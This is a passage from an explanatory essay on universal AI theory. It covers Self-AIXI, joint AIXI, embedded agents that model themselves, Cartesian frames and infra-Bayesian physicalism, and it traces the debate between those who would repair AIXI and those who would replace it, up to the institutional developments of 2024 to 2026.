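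One step can be enough because the self-model learns from the choices that result. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, once ζ has learned to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, adding another step amounts to looking two steps ahead. The self-model then learns to predict that behavior, and the horizon keeps growing. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to that of the best policy for the mixture ξ, which is AIXI's policy. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents, and Self-AIXI's did better in three environments and equally well in two.

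A self-model can also help an agent avoid damage. In the earlier example of the magnet that erases a door code, AIXI plans as if it would still enter the right code. If Self-AIXI has typed random digits after passing magnets before, its self-model predicts that it will do so again, and it takes the detour. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Self-AIXI's own rule produces every action.

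### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires realizability for the agent itself, meaning that Self-AIXI's policy must be among the policies in its self-model. Adding the policy doesn't work, because that changes the self-model, which in turn changes the policy. Catt et al. left open which interesting classes of policies meet the requirement. In 2025, Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. both showed that reflective oracles provide such a class.

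The other main assumption is that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", meaning that the gap between its expected reward and the best possible is at most slightly larger after the worst next action than after the agent's own choice. If each cycle's reward counts for 90 percent of the previous one's, the first gap must be less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the second. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

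A simple game shows what can go wrong without it. In every round, the agent can take a reward of 4 or open a door to a red button worth 10 and a blue button worth 0. Self-AIXI would certainly press red, but suppose its self-model gives only a 30 percent chance of that. Opening the door then seems to be worth 3, so the agent takes the 4. It never opens the door, so it never learns that it would press red and keeps taking the 4. This can happen even if the self-model includes the agent's true policy, with a weight of 30 percent.

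Meulemans and colleagues showed that the condition fails for Solomonoff-type mixtures, which matter most for a universal agent. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the need for this condition by having Self-AIXI take a random action at a small fixed rate. In the game, this version eventually opens the door by chance, presses red and corrects its self-model. They proved that it comes within a small margin of the best possible reward, though the margin depends on how often it explores.

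### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions are evidence only about its policy, and its percepts are evidence only about its environment. A physical agent's actions and percepts come from the same world, so a more direct approach is to treat them as a single sequence, *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂…, and apply Solomonoff induction to it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They observed that people usually assumed this obvious idea would fail, but that nobody seemed to have analyzed it in detail.

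Let ν₁, ν₂ and so on be hypotheses about the whole sequence, with prior weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. Joint AIXI's probability for the next percept *e* after history *h* and action *a* is

$$\xi_U(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(h,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi_U(h,a)}$$

The agent plans as AIXI does, but with these probabilities. In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting percepts, while here it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, including an action the agent is only considering.

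Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent pulls a lever with probability 0.9, and pulling it gives a reward of 1. Under the second, the agent pulls it with probability 0.1, and pulling it gives no reward. When joint AIXI considers pulling the lever, it raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9 and so expects a reward of 0.9. With the same two environments, AIXI expects 0.5. If pulling the lever also reduces the reward by 0.7, joint AIXI pulls it and AIXI does not. Joint AIXI thus follows a short-sighted form of evidential decision theory, since it doesn't count its planned later actions as evidence.

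An agent whose hypotheses predict its actions need not treat those actions as evidence. Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* also uses a Solomonoff mixture over complete histories, but it treats actions as interventions and updates only on the world's responses. In the lever example, the weights would stay equal until the agent saw whether the lever gave a reward. Ortega's agent also draws each action at random from its own predictions instead of maximizing reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe an intermediate mixture that likewise weights hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI or joint AIXI gives it.

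### An environment that only repeats

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's predictor on an environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its percept. The percept is also the reward, so the best policy is to output 1 forever.

AIXI's mixture predicts this environment well. If the environment's program has a weight of 2^−20, the mixture's total prediction error never exceeds 20 bits. But joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliable for a certain sequence of actions. The probability it gives to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, and the probability it gives to the whole run of percepts shrinks to zero. Wyeth and Hutter derived this from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it.

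If the sequence of actions is computable, the whole history is too, and Solomonoff induction learns to predict it. The harmful sequence must therefore be incomputable, so no hypothesis in the class can generate it. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis with the right rule for the percepts still loses weight when it predicts the actions badly.

### The repair and its limits

Normalization corrects for the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior by scaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to sum to one. If the predictor assigns 0.60 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, the normalized values are about 0.98 and 0.02.

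With this change, the predictor learns the repeating environment whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter proved the same for every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, provided the percepts never stop. The predictor's probability for the correct next percept converges to 1 even if an adversary chooses the actions.

Together, the two results show that the original predictor's error is in the missing probability. The predictor does learn not to expect the wrong percept, since the ratio of that percept's probability to the correct one's goes to zero. But if the agent interprets the missing probability as its chance of dying, as in one approach to the anvil problem, it never stops considering death a real possibility in a world that just repeats its actions.

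Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. The failure occurs only when an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI, choosing its own, may never produce a harmful sequence. But the usual guarantee for Bayesian learners doesn't apply to it, because its choices are harder to compute than its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

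Random environments are another open case. If the environment repeats the action only 90 percent of the time, nobody has shown that the normalized predictor will learn that probability when the actions are chosen adversarially. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends this far, and they also want guarantees that learning is fast. They think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture for environments, and that reflective AIXI avoids the problems neatly.

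### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, combined joint prediction with a hypothesis class that includes the agent. They were interested in groups of learning agents, where each agent's world changes as the others learn and the others also try to predict that agent.

They attribute AIXI's failure to two problems. Reflective AIXI solves the first, the grain-of-truth problem. The second is that even reflective AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world, so it can't use its own choice as evidence about agents that resemble it.

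The proposed agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together. The agent updates the weights of these universes using both its actions and its percepts. It chooses actions by the same kind of evidential reasoning as joint AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues preferred this to causal reasoning because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and because current AI models also estimate what tends to follow an action rather than what the action causes. However, evidential agents are known to do worse in the kitten problem.

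The agent's beliefs about itself and the world are coupled if learning about one tells it something about the other. For a policy π and an environment ν, Meulemans and colleagues measure this by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose each of two players runs one of two equally likely programs. If the players are certain to be copies of each other, each matching pair has probability ½ instead of ¼, so *S* is 1 bit. The standard limit on the agent's total prediction error is then 1 bit lower than if it treated the players as independent. If *S* is zero for all pairs, the new agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs.

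Real agents often resemble each other. Several AIs may come from the same base model, animals share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. A prior that favors short programs gives more weight to universes with such similarities. If an agent takes a million bits to describe, a universe with two copies takes little more than a million, while one with two unrelated agents takes about two million. Meulemans and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's prior over universes always couples the agent with its environment to some degree.

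The agent can learn only if its hypotheses include the true universe, which contains the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues showed that reflective oracles can provide such a class of hypotheses. They also constructed an alternative called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses may include programs that use the same predictor.

### When copies cooperate

One example returns to Yudkowsky's game from 2003. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each initially assigns probability α to this. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior.

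Let *m*ₖ be the share of policies, by prior weight, that defect in the first *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

This probability rises because copies always match, while independent players match only by coincidence. With these payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds ½. Suppose α is 0.1 and each round of defection halves *m*ₖ at first. The probability is 47 percent after three rounds and 64 percent after four, so both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever.

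The result depends on the prior. If 20 percent of policies always defect against a defector, *m*ₖ never falls below 0.2, and agents with an α of 0.1 defect forever. Cooperation would require an α above 1/6. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity justifies a large α.

As in the earlier copy game, AIXI can reach the same outcome with a program that treats its action as the cause of the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues calculate the same threshold for such an agent, but they object that its belief is false and that a large prior weight for it is hard to justify. The second objection is weak in this game, since a program in which the other player repeats the agent's move is very short. It is more convincing if the copy sees different things and has to act differently, because a rule that repeats moves then fails to predict the copy's action, while the hypothesis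 of a universe with two copies still predicts it.

### Two new kinds of equilibrium

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues therefore defined a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which every agent makes the best choice according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choice relates to the others', and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In repeated games, their agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe and they rule out no history in advance.

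These beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. In the stricter *embedded equilibrium*, all agents share a probability distribution *q* that determines what would happen if one of them deviated. Agents with identical priors approach an embedded equilibrium in repeated games.

Whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the distribution *q*. Each player gets 2 when both cooperate. If *q* implies that a player who defects would face another defector, the player gets only 1 by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If *q* implies that the other player would still cooperate, the defector gets 3, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues assume that nature or a designer supplies *q*, for instance through kinship or by having an AI play against itself. Their theory therefore shows what follows from a given answer to the question of logical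 counterfactuals without providing that answer.

When the agents must also learn their rewards from experience, the subjective notion of equilibrium excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues proved that any set of deterministic policies is then an equilibrium for some beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that any deviation would be disastrous, as under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. Meulemans and colleagues concluded that such agents need to explore.

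The main version of their agent also keeps one of AIXI's assumptions. It predicts its own actions, but when it plans, it replaces those predictions with the best possible policy. At the magnet, it would therefore still expect to type the correct code afterward. Versions that plan only a limited number of steps use the self-model for the steps after that, as Self-AIXI does.

### Predicting reward without a model of the world

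Kim and Lee went further in 2026 and removed the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. It can't check a prediction until the rewards arrive several cycles later, so it rotates through a set of predictors, and each one receives the outcome of its last prediction before making another.

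AIQI's future reward depends on what it will do later, so its predictors must still include one that correctly predicts the rewards its own behavior brings. A reflective oracle again makes this possible. AIXI does not need this condition because it calculates its later choices instead of predicting them.

Under this condition, Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible reward in every environment it considers. For a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each cycle's reward counting 90 percent as much as the previous one's, their proof requires that the agent make at most one choice in a thousand at random. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard for Self-AIXI, noting that agents that become optimal in this strong sense also die with certainty. An agent that makes even one random choice in a thousand will eventually drop an anvil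 on itself if one stays within reach. The theorem still holds in that case because, like the one about Thompson sampling, it compares the agent's reward only with what the agent can still achieve.

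## Repair AIXI or start over: the two cases and what each side granted

Self-AIXI and its relatives modify parts of Hutter's framework, while MIRI's researchers mostly wanted to replace it. Both sides accept that AIXI, unlike a real agent, stands outside its world, so their broadest disagreement is about what theorists should do next.

### The case for repair

Wyeth has argued for repair at the greatest length. In the introduction to the essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes universal AI as the central paradigm for agent foundations, the field that studies the basic theory of agents. Wyeth wants researchers to formalize, within the theory, the limitations that critics have described informally, and expects that they can then repair many of these limitations and that others never arise in practice.

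Wyeth considers AIXI a better model of superintelligence, within its restricted setting, than any competitor, and thinks that even most critics accept this. If AIXI fails in a situation that matters for safety, the exact reason is worth knowing because it may show when a real system would fail too. Complexity theorists have similarly turned their own failures into theorems, for example by proving that whole families of techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP. The work on joint AIXI follows the same approach. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Wyeth and Hutter used that agent to show how one way of embedding AIXI fails, rather than offering it as a good solution.

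Wyeth also thinks that some "embarrassingly small modification" of AIXI may be enough, and cites Self-AIXI and reflective oracles as reasons for hope. Another reason is that people got by as dualists for thousands of years, probably because evolution had patched the worst problems by making them feel pain, and still discovered neuroscience.

Wyeth thinks competing approaches do no better. Many people expect agents built on language models to reach general intelligence soon, but the standard way of training these models doesn't address embeddedness. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such agents as text predictors that engineers later connect to tool-using software, an arrangement it calls "Cartesian agency". The division makes it easier to swap tools and supervise the agent, but it creates a bottleneck between prediction and control. In brains, by contrast, prediction is a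 by-product of controlling a body. The boundary between model and software is not quite AIXI's, which separates the whole machine from the world. Still, the comparison supports Wyeth's point that a design can be useful without solving the philosophical problem. It doesn't show that such a design would be safe, which was the critics' main concern.

Embeddedness might even be something to avoid. Wyeth wants to delay self-improving AI and, if embeddedness is necessary for recursive self-improvement, would like to see a proof. Developers could then build useful systems while avoiding the kind of training that selects for embedded agents. But Wyeth expects such a proof to be only limited reassurance, because systems far above human level might automate the construction of embedded successors.

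Wyeth also worries that each group in agent foundations invents its own mathematics. Most of these researchers know AIXI at least in passing, so it could serve as common ground, but they have contributed little to its theory. Wyeth suspects that they overrate agents that reason endlessly about their own reasoning. Some such reasoning is useful, but each further level probably adds much less.

### The case for starting over

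Demski and Garrabrant's main objection is that AIXI treats the environment as a function from actions to percepts. In *Embedded Agency*, they describe the world as "not of type 'function'", because it already contains the agent and the action the agent will take.

A function from actions to percepts also leaves out the agent's parts. In Soares's thermometer game, for example, two programs that choose the same actions can earn different rewards, but AIXI's framework treats them as the same agent. Demski and Garrabrant add that most of the best current theories of rational choice make the same assumptions.

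Bensinger wrote in 2014 that naturalized induction might require an entirely new paradigm for intelligence, and reported that Yudkowsky considered attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction a dead end. Much of the difficulty of intelligence is in working with limited computing power, and Solomonoff induction gets its guarantees by ignoring that limit. Soares allowed that someone might train a variant of AIXI*tl* to win the trading game in which Omega reads its registers, but called this "a pretty backwards way" to study self-modification when researchers could use a simple model designed for the purpose.

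The objection about functions shows what AIXI's framework leaves out, but it doesn't show that the framework can't be extended to include what's missing. Orseau and Ring used the tools of universal AI to remove the action channel, but their model doesn't explain how an agent should choose. Removing the boundary is therefore easier than replacing it. Two later theories tried to replace it.

### Cartesian frames: the boundary as a description

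In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant kept the division between agent and environment but no longer treated it as a basic fact about the world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of ways the agent could be, a set *E* of ways the environment could be, and a function that combines them into one of the possible worlds *W*:

$$A\times E\to W$$

Anyone can put many different frames on the same set of worlds. In a football match, one frame might treat the whole team as the agent, and another might treat a single player as the agent and the teammates as part of the environment. Inputs, outputs and time are not part of the definition. Garrabrant derives versions of them from the pattern of worlds, as in this example:

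| Agent's option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry an umbrella | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Never carry one | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry one only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry one only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

The agent *controls* whether it has an umbrella, because one option guarantees an umbrella in any weather and another guarantees that it has none. It *observes* whether it is raining, because for any two options there is an option that matches the first in rain and the second in sunshine. Without the last two rows, the agent could still control the umbrella but could no longer observe the rain. Garrabrant proved that, except in trivial cases, no agent can both control and observe the same thing. If we add a column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent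 controls nothing, since no option gives it an umbrella in that world.

A frame can also describe divisions that don't follow the outline of any object. Garrabrant explains in *Boundaries vs Frames* that a boundary sorts objects into inside and outside, while a frame divides the world's possible states. Every boundary can be rewritten as a frame, but not every frame can be rewritten as a boundary.

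Frames answer the objection that AIXI's boundary is fixed and sharp. But a frame is still a function, and it assumes that the agent is free to choose among its options. Garrabrant studied what agents could do and deliberately left aside what they do or should do. A frame that includes taking the $10 as an option therefore doesn't help an agent that can prove it will take the $5.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism: an agent that looks for its own code

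In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Alexander Appel begin by criticizing Cartesian agents on several grounds. They replace the Cartesian boundary but keep more of AIXI's approach, including a preference for simple hypotheses.

In one example, somebody throws a towel over an agent's camera. The agent's hypotheses describe its percepts, so "physics changes once every pixel is black" is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. If the exception takes 20 bits to specify, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can count against it. A hypothesis that described the universe from outside would have to single out this camera among all other objects to make the same exception. If that took 10,000 bits, as in Christiano's example of the wires, the agent could safely ignore the possibility.

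Cartesian agents also can't credit a theory for explaining why they exist, because they take their existence as given. People give evolution this kind of credit when they count its explanation of their existence in its favor.

A defender of AIXI might reply that Solomonoff induction would soon learn the agent's place in the world. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners, especially those that have to act, may need much more time as hypotheses become more complex. An agent guessing an *n*-digit password may need 10^*n* attempts, so three more digits make the task a thousand times longer.

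In their theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. For example, a calculator's display depends on the product of the numbers typed into it, but the state of a nearby rock does not. This kind of dependence makes sense only if the reasoner is uncertain about the output, and Kosoy and Appel represent that uncertainty with sets of probability distributions.

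The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where a hypothetical universe runs it. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the agent expects to see the inputs its code receives there if the hypothesis is true. The agent can more or less ignore a universe that doesn't run its code anywhere. When it considers a different decision, it takes responsibility only for places where its code really received the inputs it remembers. Dai's updateless agent also takes responsibility for copies with false memories. Kosoy and Appel rejected this because an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory.

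This is the more complete of the two replacements, because it covers both learning and choice. It still uses fixed sets of actions and observations, although the agent has to find them in the world instead of being separated from the world by them. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one. The theory also doesn't allow the agent to consider a universe worse just because it runs an additional computation, even one that simulates a person in pain. About a year later, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, but still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction.

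### The concessions

Each side gave up some ground along the way:

| Date | Who, and where | What they granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An anonymous AIXI specialist, replying to Bensinger | AIXI cannot "fully understand its own workings" |
| 2014 | Soares, replying to a reader | The claims against AIXI were fairly weak and obvious |
| 2019 | Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* | AIXI is an inspiration as well as a foil |
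| 2025 | Wyeth, in a survey of objections to AIXI | Many criticisms are "roughly correct but insufficiently formal" |
| 2025 | Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on joint AIXI | A general AI would presumably need to know that it exists within its environment |

The specialist's admission is smaller than it looks, because the specialist thought the same of humans.

Soares reduced the case against AIXI to two claims: the model doesn't quite capture what Soares was looking for, and building general AI takes more than making better approximations of AIXI. But Soares kept the argument about hardware, maintaining in the same exchange that AIXI*tl* would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, since it assumes it will go on acting like AIXI*tl*.

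The title of Wyeth's survey originally promised "Rebuttals" to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth changed the word to "Responses", calling the old title "a drastic overstatement". Wyeth also reconsidered Christiano's 2016 argument that some short programs might compute whole universes, with civilizations that know others use Solomonoff's prior to make predictions. These civilizations could run simulations designed to mislead anyone who relies on the prior. Kosoy and Appel make a similar charge against Cartesian agents. Wyeth at first replied that nobody had proved this and that the hypothesis should lose weight as observations continue to agree with ordinary physics. Wyeth now finds the argument plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can keep an agent from exploring.

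Hutter's name on the 2025 paper is notable because its title assumes that universal AI has "embeddedness failures". In it, Wyeth and Hutter also call MIRI's reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But the failure they proved concerns joint AIXI's predictor, not the original AIXI.

### What became of the program

MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a separate research push, which MIRI had begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. On June 14, 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced rapidly they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.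 MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship. The institute had meanwhile turned to persuading policymakers and the public that frontier AI development must stop.

The decision was about time, and the announcement mentions no flaw in the critique of AIXI. It praised the team's work as "stellar".

That August, after a little over a month without a job, Demski announced in *Leaving MIRI seeking funding* an account for donations and a plan to keep working on the same questions. The main question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its desirable properties, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. *Understanding Trust*, which Demski co-wrote in 2025, continues this work. Demski also wanted to do more of the research in public, having found that secrecy at MIRI was exhausting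 and slowed progress by cutting off feedback.

Agent foundations research continues outside MIRI. The program of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University, included embedded agency, updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian learning theory. The organization Iliad scheduled the next one for March 2026, with about 35 participants, according to its announcement, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. The topics of ILIAD 2026, a larger conference on the mathematics of AI alignment planned for that August with more than 100 people, also included agent foundations.

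Universal-AI researchers have been building their own institutions. Hutter wanted regular meetings between conferences and more mentors for students, because more people apply to work with him than he can supervise. Wyeth helped create a website for this purpose and, in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*, invited researchers in agent foundations and AI safety to join.

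In 2026 Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, an AI safety organization with Hutter as research director. It aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence threatens human survival and to develop theoretically grounded safeguards. The team plans to prove results about AIXI first, then apply the most promising ideas to agents built on language models. Its members believe that agents that keep learning from reward over long periods will converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If they are right, AIXI's failures are a guide to how real systems could fail, and the critics' arguments matter more to the people repairing AIXI than to those who wanted to start over.
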